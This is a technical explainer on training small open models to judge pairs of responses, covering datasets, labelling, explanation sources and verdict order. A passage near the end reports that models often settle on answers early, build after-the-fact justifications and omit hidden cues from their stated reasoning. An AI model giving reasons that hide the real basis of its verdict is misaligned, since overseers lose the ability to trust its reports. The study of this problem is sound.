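# Training small open models to judge pairs of responses

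## What a pairwise judge model is and why small ones are trained

A pairwise judge model is a language model that compares two responses to the same prompt and decides which is better. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots, choose between versions of a model and label training data, work that would otherwise require people to read thousands of answers. Many judges are large commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successors, which work from written instructions alone. Since 2023 researchers have also trained small judges, starting from open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. "Small" here means roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics card.

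### The task

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the task as a mapping:

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the two responses, V is the verdict, and C is an optional explanation. The explanation normally comes before the verdict. Language models produce text from left to right, so a verdict that follows the explanation can draw on its reasoning. Some judges can also declare a tie, and others take extra input. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added a criterion for the comparison and a reference answer.

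Suppose a shop sells pens at three for $2, and the question asks the price of twelve. Response A gives the answer in one line: $8. Response B restates the problem under a heading, works through it in numbered steps and concludes that twelve pens cost $24. A good judgment might read:

> Twelve pens make four groups of three, and each group costs $2, so the total is $8. Response A gives that figure. Response B treats $2 as the price of one pen and gets $24, which is wrong no matter how clear its layout is. Verdict: A.

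Here is a bad one:

> Response A is short and easy to read. Response B is far longer than the question needs. Verdict: A.

The second verdict is right, but its explanation doesn't address the price. If the short response had given $24 and the long one $8, the same reasoning would have picked the wrong answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "a correct preference on the wrong evaluation basis" in *RightDiff*. They separate material differences, which affect factual correctness, valid reasoning or compliance with the prompt, from immaterial ones such as length and decorative formatting. Length is material only when the prompt includes a length requirement.

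A test that counts only verdicts gives both judgments full marks. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore planted a single flaw in one of two conversations. They credited a judge only if it chose the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw.

Strong models also make mistakes on problems like the pens. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. In one case, the answers it was grading misled it on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. When GPT-4 solved each problem first and was then given its own solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 in 20.

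### Comparing two responses or scoring one

A pointwise judge receives one response and returns a score or a pass/fail label. Given only Response B, it has to find the pricing error without another answer to compare. A pairwise judge gets both $8 and $24, which cannot both be right, so the conflict shows which step to check. This may partly explain why small models do better with pairs. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports that small judges were close to random guessing when assessing single reasoning traces but did much better when comparing traces. That test took its correct labels from a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it measured agreement with that model rather than with people.

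Pairwise judging also has drawbacks. Ranking n models by comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, so ten models need 45 comparisons, whereas a pointwise judge would need ten scores. Presenting two responses together can also magnify irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses that a judge had rejected, making them sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrites reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of preferences based on separate scores. The judges were four open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters that had not been trained as judges, and the larger ones were about as susceptible to the rewrites as the smaller ones.

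Pairwise judges also tend to pick a winner even when neither response is better, and their verdicts don't show the size of any difference. When Tripathi and colleagues built pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well, pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases, while separate scoring gave equal marks in 85 to 93%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in GPT-4o-mini, whose average scores for two sets of responses differed by 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. In pairwise mode it still picked winners, and often picked different ones when the comparisons were repeated.

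Users who want to know how serious a fault is may therefore prefer scores. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter judge, reports that this preference came up in more than 100 user interviews. Pairwise judging is still the dominant format for judge models, according to Singh and colleagues, and it suits the common case where a developer must choose between two candidates.

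### Judges and reward models

A reward model scores responses to guide the training of another model. The traditional kind, which *RRC* (2026) classes as discriminative, replaces the language model's text output with a single number. It might give Response A 0.4 and Response B 1.7. A developer could see that B had won, but not that the model had missed the price per pen. Tang and colleagues point out that a scalar score cannot show where an error is or what type it is.

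A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) places judge models that write critiques in this group. The same model can thus serve as a judge in an evaluation and as a reward model in training. It can even supply a number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual method, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the verdict token:

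score(A) = log π(t_A | x)

Here x is the full input, t_A is the token for verdict A, and π is the model's probability for it. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, their scores are about −0.11 and −2.30. Some judge models write only a verdict. These take less compute to run, but a verdict alone, like a scalar score, gives the reader no reason for the choice.

### From prompting GPT-4 to training open judges

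Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the overlap in wording between a response and a reference text. They work poorly for open-ended questions, where two good answers may share few words. In 2023 researchers began using GPT-4 to judge responses instead. Zheng and colleagues, whose study did much to establish the practice, collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, both figures fell to roughly two-thirds. GPT-4 was also fast and explained its choices.

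Open judges followed within months. Zheng and colleagues had themselves fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on human votes, with promising early results, and PandaLM and JudgeLM were among the first judges trained specifically to compare responses. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, estimated that using GPT-4 to evaluate four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, put the bill for a commercial judge in general terms:

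cost = N × (αB_in + βB)

N is the number of judgments, B_in and B are the lengths of the input and output in tokens, and α and β are the prices per token. Pairwise judging increases B_in because each input contains two responses. Explanations increase B, and N doubles if the developer runs every pair in both orders to guard against position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears.

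A local judge avoids the fee but still needs hardware and time. *PEDANTS* (2024) reports that judging 10,000 short answers with GPT-4 cost about $120 and took a little over two hours, while Prometheus 2 had no fee but took almost 19 hours on one graphics card. Newer small judges can be much quicker. *FairJudge* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model made 1,000 full judgments in about 17 minutes on one consumer card. The tasks and hardware differ, so the two results do not measure progress exactly, but at *FairJudge*'s speed, running time is no longer much of an objection.

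Another motive was privacy, since a hospital or a bank may be unable to send its users' conversations to an outside company and can keep them in-house with a local judge. A local judge's weights also stay fixed. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) complained in *PandaLM* that providers disclosed too little about changes to their models, which made evaluations hard to reproduce. If a provider updates its judge between March and June, a developer cannot tell whether a higher score in June reflects a better chatbot or a more lenient judge.

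The last reason to train a small judge is to fit it to a particular standard. If a third response to the pens question reached $8 and showed the working, a teacher would choose it over Response A, while a shopper might want only the figure. General models have their own leanings on such matters, and training can replace them with the user's. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, separately on six narrow yes-or-no criteria, including hallucination and the leakage of unsafe content. Its average macro-F1, a score that weights both labels equally, rose from 74.5 to 90.4. The best untrained commercial model in the comparison, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 78.6, though it did better on one criterion, the correct use of software tools.

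That is a large margin over a recent model, but the test favoured the trained judge, which had learned from examples labelled in the same way as the test items. Gemini had only a written prompt. The trained judge also judged single responses in this test, although its training included pairs. The comparison is still realistic for a user who has a settled criterion and a stock of labelled examples.

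### The case for an untrained general model

A strong general model that was not trained to judge may still do better than a small trained judge, particularly when the criteria are broad or keep changing. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialised judges did not consistently beat general models on standard tests, even at 70 billion parameters. On pairs of research ideas, *LigBench* (2026) found that stronger models were consistently more accurate. Both of its trained models also beat their untrained versions, which supports training.

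Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general models and five specialised ones on eight tasks, such as detecting harmful or false content. They found that GPT-4o and several open models of 32 billion parameters or more agreed closely with human labels, and concluded that most specialised models were too limited for general-purpose judging. Their evidence is modest because one person labelled all 534 items, none of the main tasks asked for a choice between two chatbot responses, and four of the five specialised models were safety filters. Of the general models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, only Qwen2.5 7B passed the first round of accuracy tests.

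Laddha and colleagues report more favourable results for small untrained models. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, judged answers as correct or incorrect with 89.55% accuracy. But it was given the correct answer, so in the pens problem it would only need to compare $24 with $8. On open-ended conversations, Phi-4 dropped to ninth place among the 16 judges.

General models are still the more common choice, at least in medicine, where *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found them in 43 of 49 studies. Claims that a small judge beats large models depend on which large models it was compared with. The commercial models in the main *RightDiff* comparison, for instance, date from 2024. Training a small judge makes the most sense when the standard is narrow and stable and labelled examples exist. Otherwise, a developer who can afford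 a current general model and is free to send it the data has less reason to train one.

### From labelled pairs to a tested judge

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on examples of one job, so that its parameters shift towards doing that job well. For a judge, each example contains a question, two responses and the judgment that the model should produce. A teacher model is a stronger model that supplies some of this material, usually the explanations. A held-out test set is a group of comparisons that the developer keeps out of training, so that a good score cannot come from memorised answers. The work usually runs as follows:

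1. The developer gathers prompts with two responses each and records which response is better. The label may come from people, from a stronger model or, as with the pens, from an answer that anyone can check.
2. A teacher model writes the explanations, because human ones are expensive. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, sampled 20 judgments per prompt from a 70-billion-parameter teacher and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the label. This filter has a gap: both of the pens explanations above end in "A", so both would pass.
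3. The small model trains on the results. It may learn to reproduce the good judgments, to favour them over bad ones, or to find its own way to correct verdicts through reinforcement learning, in which it earns a reward for each success. For *Selene Mini*, which combined imitation with preference training on 577,000 examples, this step took 16 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards.
4. The developer runs the judge on the held-out set, preferably with each pair in both orders, and counts how often its verdicts match the labels.
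5. Further tests use material that differs from the training data, such as new questions or responses from newer models. Singh and colleagues tested their judges on fresh responses to familiar questions and then on questions absent from training, and every judge lost some accuracy on the unfamiliar questions.

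## Choosing and labelling the comparison pairs

A small judge learns what counts as a better response from its training pairs. If the labels favour long answers, the judge will probably favour them too. Developers therefore have to decide early who or what picks the winner of each pair, and which pairs to keep. Labels come from people, stronger models or checkable answers, and each source introduces its own kind of error.

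### Labels from people

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA released 40,476 human-labelled comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and had two of 17 models answer each one. A little under half of the pairs are general, and the rest cover science, programming and 13 languages other than English.

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labelled the pairs. Science pairs went to annotators with a relevant degree, programming pairs to people with experience as software engineers, and multilingual pairs to fluent speakers. Annotators could use a search engine to check facts but could not use a language model. Three to five annotators independently rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, though an annotator could declare that neither response was valid.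 Each annotator also explained their rating in 10 to 50 words.

The team then filtered the ratings:

1. They dropped a pair if any annotator had called both responses invalid.
2. They kept the three ratings that agreed most closely.
3. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points.
4. They averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.

Suppose five annotators rate a pair −3, −2, −2, 1 and 2. The three closest ratings average −2.33, so the label is −2 and the first response is preferred. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, a tie. The dataset includes ties, but the team left them out when training its reward models.

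Agreement among annotators was 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This overstates how often two annotators would agree on a new pair, because it was calculated after the filter removed the ratings that disagreed most. Under the rules, annotators also skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so training a judge for such answers would require other data.

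Careful annotators can still label something other than what the developer wants to measure. Wang and colleagues told their programming annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the programming pairs scored 54.8% on the coding problems in JudgeBench, a public test in which only correctness counts. A model trained only on the science pairs scored 66.7%. The team suspects the emphasis on style explains the poor result, and regards the programming pairs as a complement to data on correctness.

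### Labels from a stronger model

A stronger model can label far more pairs than people can, but it repeats its mistakes across the whole dataset. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 picks the right response in 86.0% of pairs on RewardBench, a public test covering chat, safety and reasoning, and this limits the quality of any dataset it labels. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. OpenAI's terms can also restrict commercial use of the labels.

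Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model labelling in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started with a reward model trained on a small filtered dataset and added pairs that had been checked in different ways. Checking by language models alone raised the average test score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points. When the language models were shown similar pairs that people had already labelled, the score was 0.9 points higher than when they checked without them.

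In a second experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. When annotators also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, the score rose to 72.1. It reached 74.2 with a full checking procedure, which included using search engines, running code and consulting language models. The advantage of human labels in this study therefore came largely from giving people the means to check an answer. Unlike NVIDIA, which banned language models, Liu and colleagues allowed annotators to consult them but required people to make the final decision.

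### Answers that can be checked

Some questions have answers that can be checked, so labelling a pair requires no opinion. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, sampled several solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions with known answers. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and labelled the correct one the winner. Developers can label pairs of programs in the same way by running the programs against tests.

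This kind of label depends only on the final answer, so a response that solves the pens problem by subtracting four from twelve also gets $8 and would win the pair. Checkable questions also cover only part of a general judge's work. When Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter judge on the maths pairs, its RewardBench score for reasoning rose from 78.5 to 83.0, but its score on difficult chat questions stayed at about 59. Labelling programs by whether they pass tests has the opposite problem to the one in HelpSteer3-Preference, because code that passes every test may still be unreadable.

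### Building pairs on purpose

Two responses from ordinary models can differ in accuracy, length, tone and layout at once, so a label does not show which difference determined the choice. A developer who produces one of the responses to a specification can control how the two differ and knows in advance which one should win.

One way to make a pair is to insert errors into a good response. RM-Bench, a public test for reward models, pairs good responses written by GPT-4o with altered versions, some of which differ by a single word. People confirmed that the original was right and the altered version wrong. The two responses in such a pair are nearly identical in style, so a judge has to find the error.

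Another way to produce the losing response is to answer a slightly different question. For *Self-Taught Evaluators*, a model answered the original prompt, then wrote a related prompt with a different meaning and answered that as well as it could. The second answer became the loser. In the pens example, the altered question might give the price as $2 per pen, so a clear, confident solution ending in $24 would be right for the altered question but wrong for the original. Wang and colleagues also tried asking for a bad answer directly. The resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, against 83.8 with altered questions, perhaps because deliberately bad answers are easier to spot.

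The method depends on the second answer failing the original question. If the altered prompt asks for the price of four packs of three pens, $8 is correct for both prompts and the label is wrong. Wang and colleagues partly guarded against this by sampling 15 judgments of each pair and discarding the pair if none matched the intended label. But that step also discards correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for the model to judge correctly.

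The judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3 after five rounds of training on its own successful judgments. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs peaked at 87.0, although those pairs gave better results on reasoning. The judge's agreement with human voters rose much less, from 77.8% to 78.9%, on the MT-Bench data that Zheng and colleagues collected. All these results come from a 70-billion-parameter model, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the method works for smaller ones.

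### Length and style as a data problem

The choice of training pairs can affect how much a judge favours longer responses. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter model, one on English pairs and one on multilingual pairs. When both responses in an RM-Bench pair were concise, each model chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong response was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%. On JudgeBench, however, the multilingual model scored lower, at 69.4% against 73.7%.

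Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, tried to counter such habits by adding pairs in which the wrong answer was the more attractive one. They first examined the errors of several judges and identified six biases:

- **Length:** preferring the longer response.
- **Concreteness:** trusting citations, figures and technical terms regardless of accuracy.
- **Empty reference:** accepting invented content when the prompt refers to a text that the user forgot to include.
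- **Content continuation:** preferring a response that continues the user's text over one that follows the instruction.
- **Nested instruction:** preferring an answer to a question inside the text that the user supplied.
- **Familiar knowledge:** preferring a well-known fact or saying to what the prompt asked for.

Length mattered most once the bad response was more than twice as long as the good one. Park and colleagues tried asking GPT-4 for wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but this did not work well, so they asked for errors instead. For some pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a response with a specified fault, such as a wrong fact or a missing part, and GPT-4 checked that the response was wrong. For others, GPT-4 answered an altered version of the question, while the answer to the real question came from a weaker model or an existing reference, so the off-topic response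 tended to be more polished.

They then discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter judge got right. This and the checks for faulty responses removed about 60% of the material and left 8,504 pairs.

To test the pairs, Park and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one on about 268,000 existing preference examples and the other on the same examples plus the new pairs. The new pairs made up only about 3% of the second mixture, yet that version did better in every category of the three main tests. One of these tests, LLMBar, includes polished responses that ignore the instruction. Even without the new pairs, training on the existing examples raised average accuracy on those items from 44.8% to 63.7%.

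### Selecting 80,000 pairs from 378,000

Developers can also improve a dataset by discarding most of it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, began with about 378,000 public preference pairs. Roughly 93% came from Magpie, a group of four synthetic datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, had scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest and lowest became the winner and loser. Liu and colleagues reduced the collection as follows:

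1. They gave each Magpie pair the average ArmoRM score of its two responses, as a rough measure of quality.
2. ArmoRM often rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones. Liu and colleagues took this for a fault in the scoring and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models.
3. They kept the top 30% of maths pairs, the top 30% of programming pairs and the top 10% of everything else. This left 59,539 Magpie pairs, half of them about maths.
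4. From WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, they built pairs in which refusing won for harmful requests and helping won for harmless ones. They kept only prompts designed to mislead a model, and only those that an earlier version of their reward model already judged correctly. Including the harder ones had damaged its general performance.
5. From HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, they took the 7,221 pairs whose winner had the higher human rating for helpfulness. They added all 8,504 OffsetBias pairs.

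The final set had 81,973 pairs. Liu and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on it and compared them with models trained on the full 378,000 pairs and on another team's collection of 700,000. The average RewardBench scores were:

| Training pairs | 8-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 (another collection) | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| 378,000 (before selection) | 91.8 | 92.6 |
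| About 80,000 (after selection) | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Discarding nearly four-fifths of the pairs raised the scores by 0.7 and 1.2 points. Switching from the 700,000-pair collection to the 378,000-pair one had already raised them by more than four points, so most of the improvement over the larger collection came from using different sources. Selection also reduced the compute needed for training, and the savings would be larger for a judge that needs a written explanation for every pair.

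RewardBench overstated the result, and some of its prompts were also in the training data. Liu and colleagues later raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 94.9 with a further selection of 66,000 pairs, but said they could not tell whether this was real progress or overfitting. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted, a version trained without the overlapping prompts chose correctly only 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. About a tenth of that version's training pairs came from OffsetBias, so adding such pairs to a mixture does not guarantee resistance to style.

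### Keeping 26 million pairs

By contrast, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs for the second Skywork project, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and kept 26 million. They started with the 80,000-pair set and worked in two stages.

In the first stage, people checked some pairs and language models labelled others, about a million in total over eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the model-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. It then searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those that the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. The number of similar pairs to fetch, k, depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the correct winner:

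k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

For each wrong judgment, eight similar pairs were added. For each correct judgment, four were added if it was hesitant (p = 0.6) and one if it was confident (p = 0.9). Language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts.

The second stage used no new human labels. The team kept pairs whose existing labels agreed with its best reward model and sent the others to language models for another judgment. It also tested for agreement with a separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs.

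The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven public tests, compared with 69.1 for the 2024 model built on the same Llama model. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the score rose from 49.3% to 86.5%. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have seen little reason to collect more data, because the score there rose only from 93.1 to 96.4.

Both dataset size and checking changed between the two projects, so comparing the headline scores cannot separate their effects. In experiments on an earlier, 16-million-pair version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding checked pairs kept raising the score. Wrong labels seem to have been part of the problem, because scores improved again when the team reversed the labels of discarded pairs and put them back into training. An experimental 8-billion-parameter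 model trained this way averaged 88.6.

The projects suggest that more pairs help once someone has checked the labels but do little before that, and that a useful set can be far smaller than 26 million. In a preliminary training run, about 290,000 of the checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. All the Skywork models produce scores rather than text. Training a judge to explain its verdicts would also require explanations, and at 200 words each, 26 million of them would total more than five billion words.

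### Counterfactual pairs for judging single responses

Pairs can also improve a judge that will only ever see one response at a time. Zangooei and colleagues used them to train the Qwen3-8B judges for six yes-or-no criteria whose scores appeared in the comparison with Gemini. Their method, Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation, starts with a single response that already has a label, and works in four steps:

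1. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, writes another response to the same question that should receive the opposite label. In one case, the question was how to pickpocket a stranger. The original response gave instructions, and the new one refused.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, audits the pair by choosing the response that meets the criterion. It does this twice, with the responses in opposite orders.
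3. The pair goes into the training set only if both choices match the intended labels. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. The small model trains on the original single responses and on the accepted pairs, with each pair in both orders.

Auditing each pair with the responses in both orders guards against position bias, but it cannot detect errors that DeepSeek-R1 makes consistently, such as treating an evasive answer as a refusal.

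The finished judge evaluates only one response at a time. Its average macro-F1 was 90.4 when trained on both pairs and single responses, against 87.9 with single responses alone. The improvement was largest for hallucination, at 4.7 points, and for safety leakage it was no bigger than the normal variation between runs. Training on pairs alone, which show which response is better but not where to draw the line between a pass and a fail, gave only 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5.

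The usual alternative, which Kim and colleagues used for *Prometheus 2*, is to train one model on single responses and another on pairs, then average their parameters. Zangooei and colleagues found that this gave 86.6 at best with a single averaging weight across the criteria, which is lower than training on single responses alone. They explain the difference with an approximation. For a single parameter, let θ_point and θ_pair be the best values for the two kinds of data, and let w be the share of single-response examples. Training on both together then leads to:

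θ_joint = [w·H_point·θ_point + (1 − w)·H_pair·θ_pair] / [w·H_point + (1 − w)·H_pair]

H_point and H_pair measure how sharply errors grow as the parameter moves away from its best value for single responses, θ_point, and its best value for pairs, θ_pair. Suppose θ_point is 0, θ_pair is 1, w is one half, H_point is 9 and H_pair is 1. Joint training settles at 0.1, close to θ_point. Averaging the two models with equal weights gives 0.5 because it doesn't take H_point and H_pair into account. When the two H values are equal, both methods give the same result.

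The 2.5-point gain is uncertain because each model was trained only once. The ten test runs behind each score do not measure how much the score would change with a new training run. Adding the pairs also nearly doubled the number of training examples while the number of passes through the data stayed the same, so some of the gain may come from longer training. For the correctness criterion, the same question could appear in both the training and test data with different answers. For the criterion of whether a text reads as AI-generated, five large models voted on the labels, so a high score means agreement with those models.

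### A small set of human scores

For a narrow task, a modest amount of human labelling may be enough. In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to score answers about the Singapore Prison Service. They wrote 97 questions based on the service's website and had seven small models answer each one, for 679 responses in total. Experts scored every response twice, from −2 to 2, on six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Wang and Lee kept both sets of scores instead of forcing the experts to agree. Like the counterfactual judges, the resulting model scores single responses, and it gives six numbers without an explanation.

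To get more training examples from the same data, Wang and Lee reworded the instructions, shuffled the order of the question, context and answer, and hid some words at random. They measured agreement with the human scores using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The trained model reached 0.58, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5-mini, the best of four GPT models tested without this training.

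The comparison favours the trained model in several ways. Wang and Lee split the data into training and test sets after making the altered copies, so versions of the same response could end up in both sets. Training without the altered copies gave about 0.44, which is probably a safer guide, although different answers to the same question could still be in both sets. They tested no commercial models outside the GPT series. They give no figure for how well the human scorers agreed, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remained above 0.58.

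## Where the explanations come from and what they add

Most preference datasets record only which response won. To train a judge that explains its verdicts, a developer has to add explanations to the labelled pairs. The judge will learn to imitate these explanations, so they need to give the real reasons one response is better than the other.

### Four sources of explanations

People can write the explanations, as the annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference did, but few datasets include human-written explanations. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mainly to cost, because explaining a choice takes much longer than choosing a label.

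A teacher model can write longer explanations for far more pairs. For *RightDiff*, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, explain about 109,000 pairs without access to the labels. They then discarded any explanation that reached the wrong verdict or quoted words that did not appear in the responses.

The model in training can also write its own explanations. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model judge each pair eight times and sorted the judgments by whether the verdict matched the human label. This needs no teacher, but the filter is weak when there are only two possible verdicts. A model that guessed at random would get at least one of eight verdicts right 99.6% of the time (1 − 0.5⁸), so the filter would keep an explanation for nearly every pair.

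A model often picks the same response all eight times, and if that response is the wrong one, there is no correct judgment to keep. For these cases, Ye and colleagues also told the model which response was better and asked it for a judgment that agreed. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) used the same approach to add reasons to existing preference pairs. They were training models to answer questions rather than to judge answers, and the added reasons cut the data they needed by up to two-thirds.

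### Justification after the fact

A model that knows the verdict in advance can make a plausible case for it whether or not it is right. Suppose a labelling error marks Response B, which prices the twelve pens at $24, as the winner. A model asked to justify that label might write:

> Response B restates the problem, sets out each step and ends with a clear conclusion. Response A gives a number with no working. Verdict: B.

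Every observation here is true, but the explanation leaves out the price, which would have counted against the verdict. A judge trained on such text would learn to favor layout over arithmetic. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, a 2026 paper on reasoning written backwards from a known answer, warns of explanations that "merely justify precommitted answers".

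Ye and colleagues exploited this tendency. They gave the model a wrong hint as well as a right one, then trained the judge to imitate the judgments produced with the right hint and avoid those produced with the wrong one. When they left the hinted judgments out of training, the judge's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 77.4% on maths and from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing. Explanations written to support a given answer can therefore be useful in training, although some of the benefit may have come from covering pairs that ordinary sampling missed.

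Zhang and colleagues tried to filter out poor justifications by deleting every mention of the rating from each one and checking whether another model could still infer the rating from what remained. They used the surviving justifications to rewrite commercial judges' instructions, and the judges' agreement with human ratings rose on all three tasks tested. But on two of the tasks, reasoning written without knowledge of the answer worked better. The filter would also pass the justification for Response B above, because its text still points clearly to B.

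Chen and colleagues divided the teacher's work into steps so that it could not shape its criteria around a favourite:

1. The teacher lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial, without naming a winner.
2. It writes evaluation criteria from the question and the list of differences, with the responses themselves hidden.
3. It sees the responses again and compares them on each criterion.
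4. It weighs the results and gives a verdict.

In the pens example, the second step might produce the criterion "uses the correct price per group", which favours neither response until someone checks the arithmetic. The first step is still a weak point, because if the teacher misses the price when listing differences, it will also leave the price out of the criteria.

### Explaining before or after the verdict

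The order of the output determines whether an explanation can affect the verdict at all. With x for the input, C for the explanation and V for the verdict, the two orders are:

Explanation first: P(C, V | x) = P(C | x) · P(V | C, x)

Verdict first: P(V, C | x) = P(V | x) · P(C | V, x)

The verdict depends on the explanation in the first line, but only on the input in the second. In the second case, a judge that writes "B" and then calculates that twelve pens cost $8 can't use that calculation to correct its verdict.

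Putting the verdict first saves compute because the developer can stop generation after one token. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges told to give a verdict with no explanation became less consistent on both easy and hard material.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined the effects of reading a judge's verdict from its first token. Three Qwen3 judges did not start with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers forced a choice on such pairs, swapping the two responses changed the verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when they let the judge finish writing. The forced judge mostly chose whichever response came first. Overall accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. Even when a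 judge started with a verdict, its reasoning ended at the other one on up to 5.5% of pairs.

Writing the explanation first does not guarantee that it shapes the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) presents evidence that leading models often settle on an answer early and then build an argument for it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work by Turpin and colleagues in which models relied on hidden cues and left them out of their stated reasoning. Similarly, a judge that favors Response B because of its headings could praise its "thorough method" and never mention the headings.

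### Do explanations raise accuracy?

Reasoning before the verdict clearly helps some untrained judges. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering, and a mode that skips this step. The prompts were the same in both modes, and each RewardBench pair appeared in both orders. The accuracy scores were:

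| Model and mode | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no thinking | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| 0.6B, thinking | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| 1.7B, no thinking | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| 1.7B, thinking | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| 4B, no thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| 4B, thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

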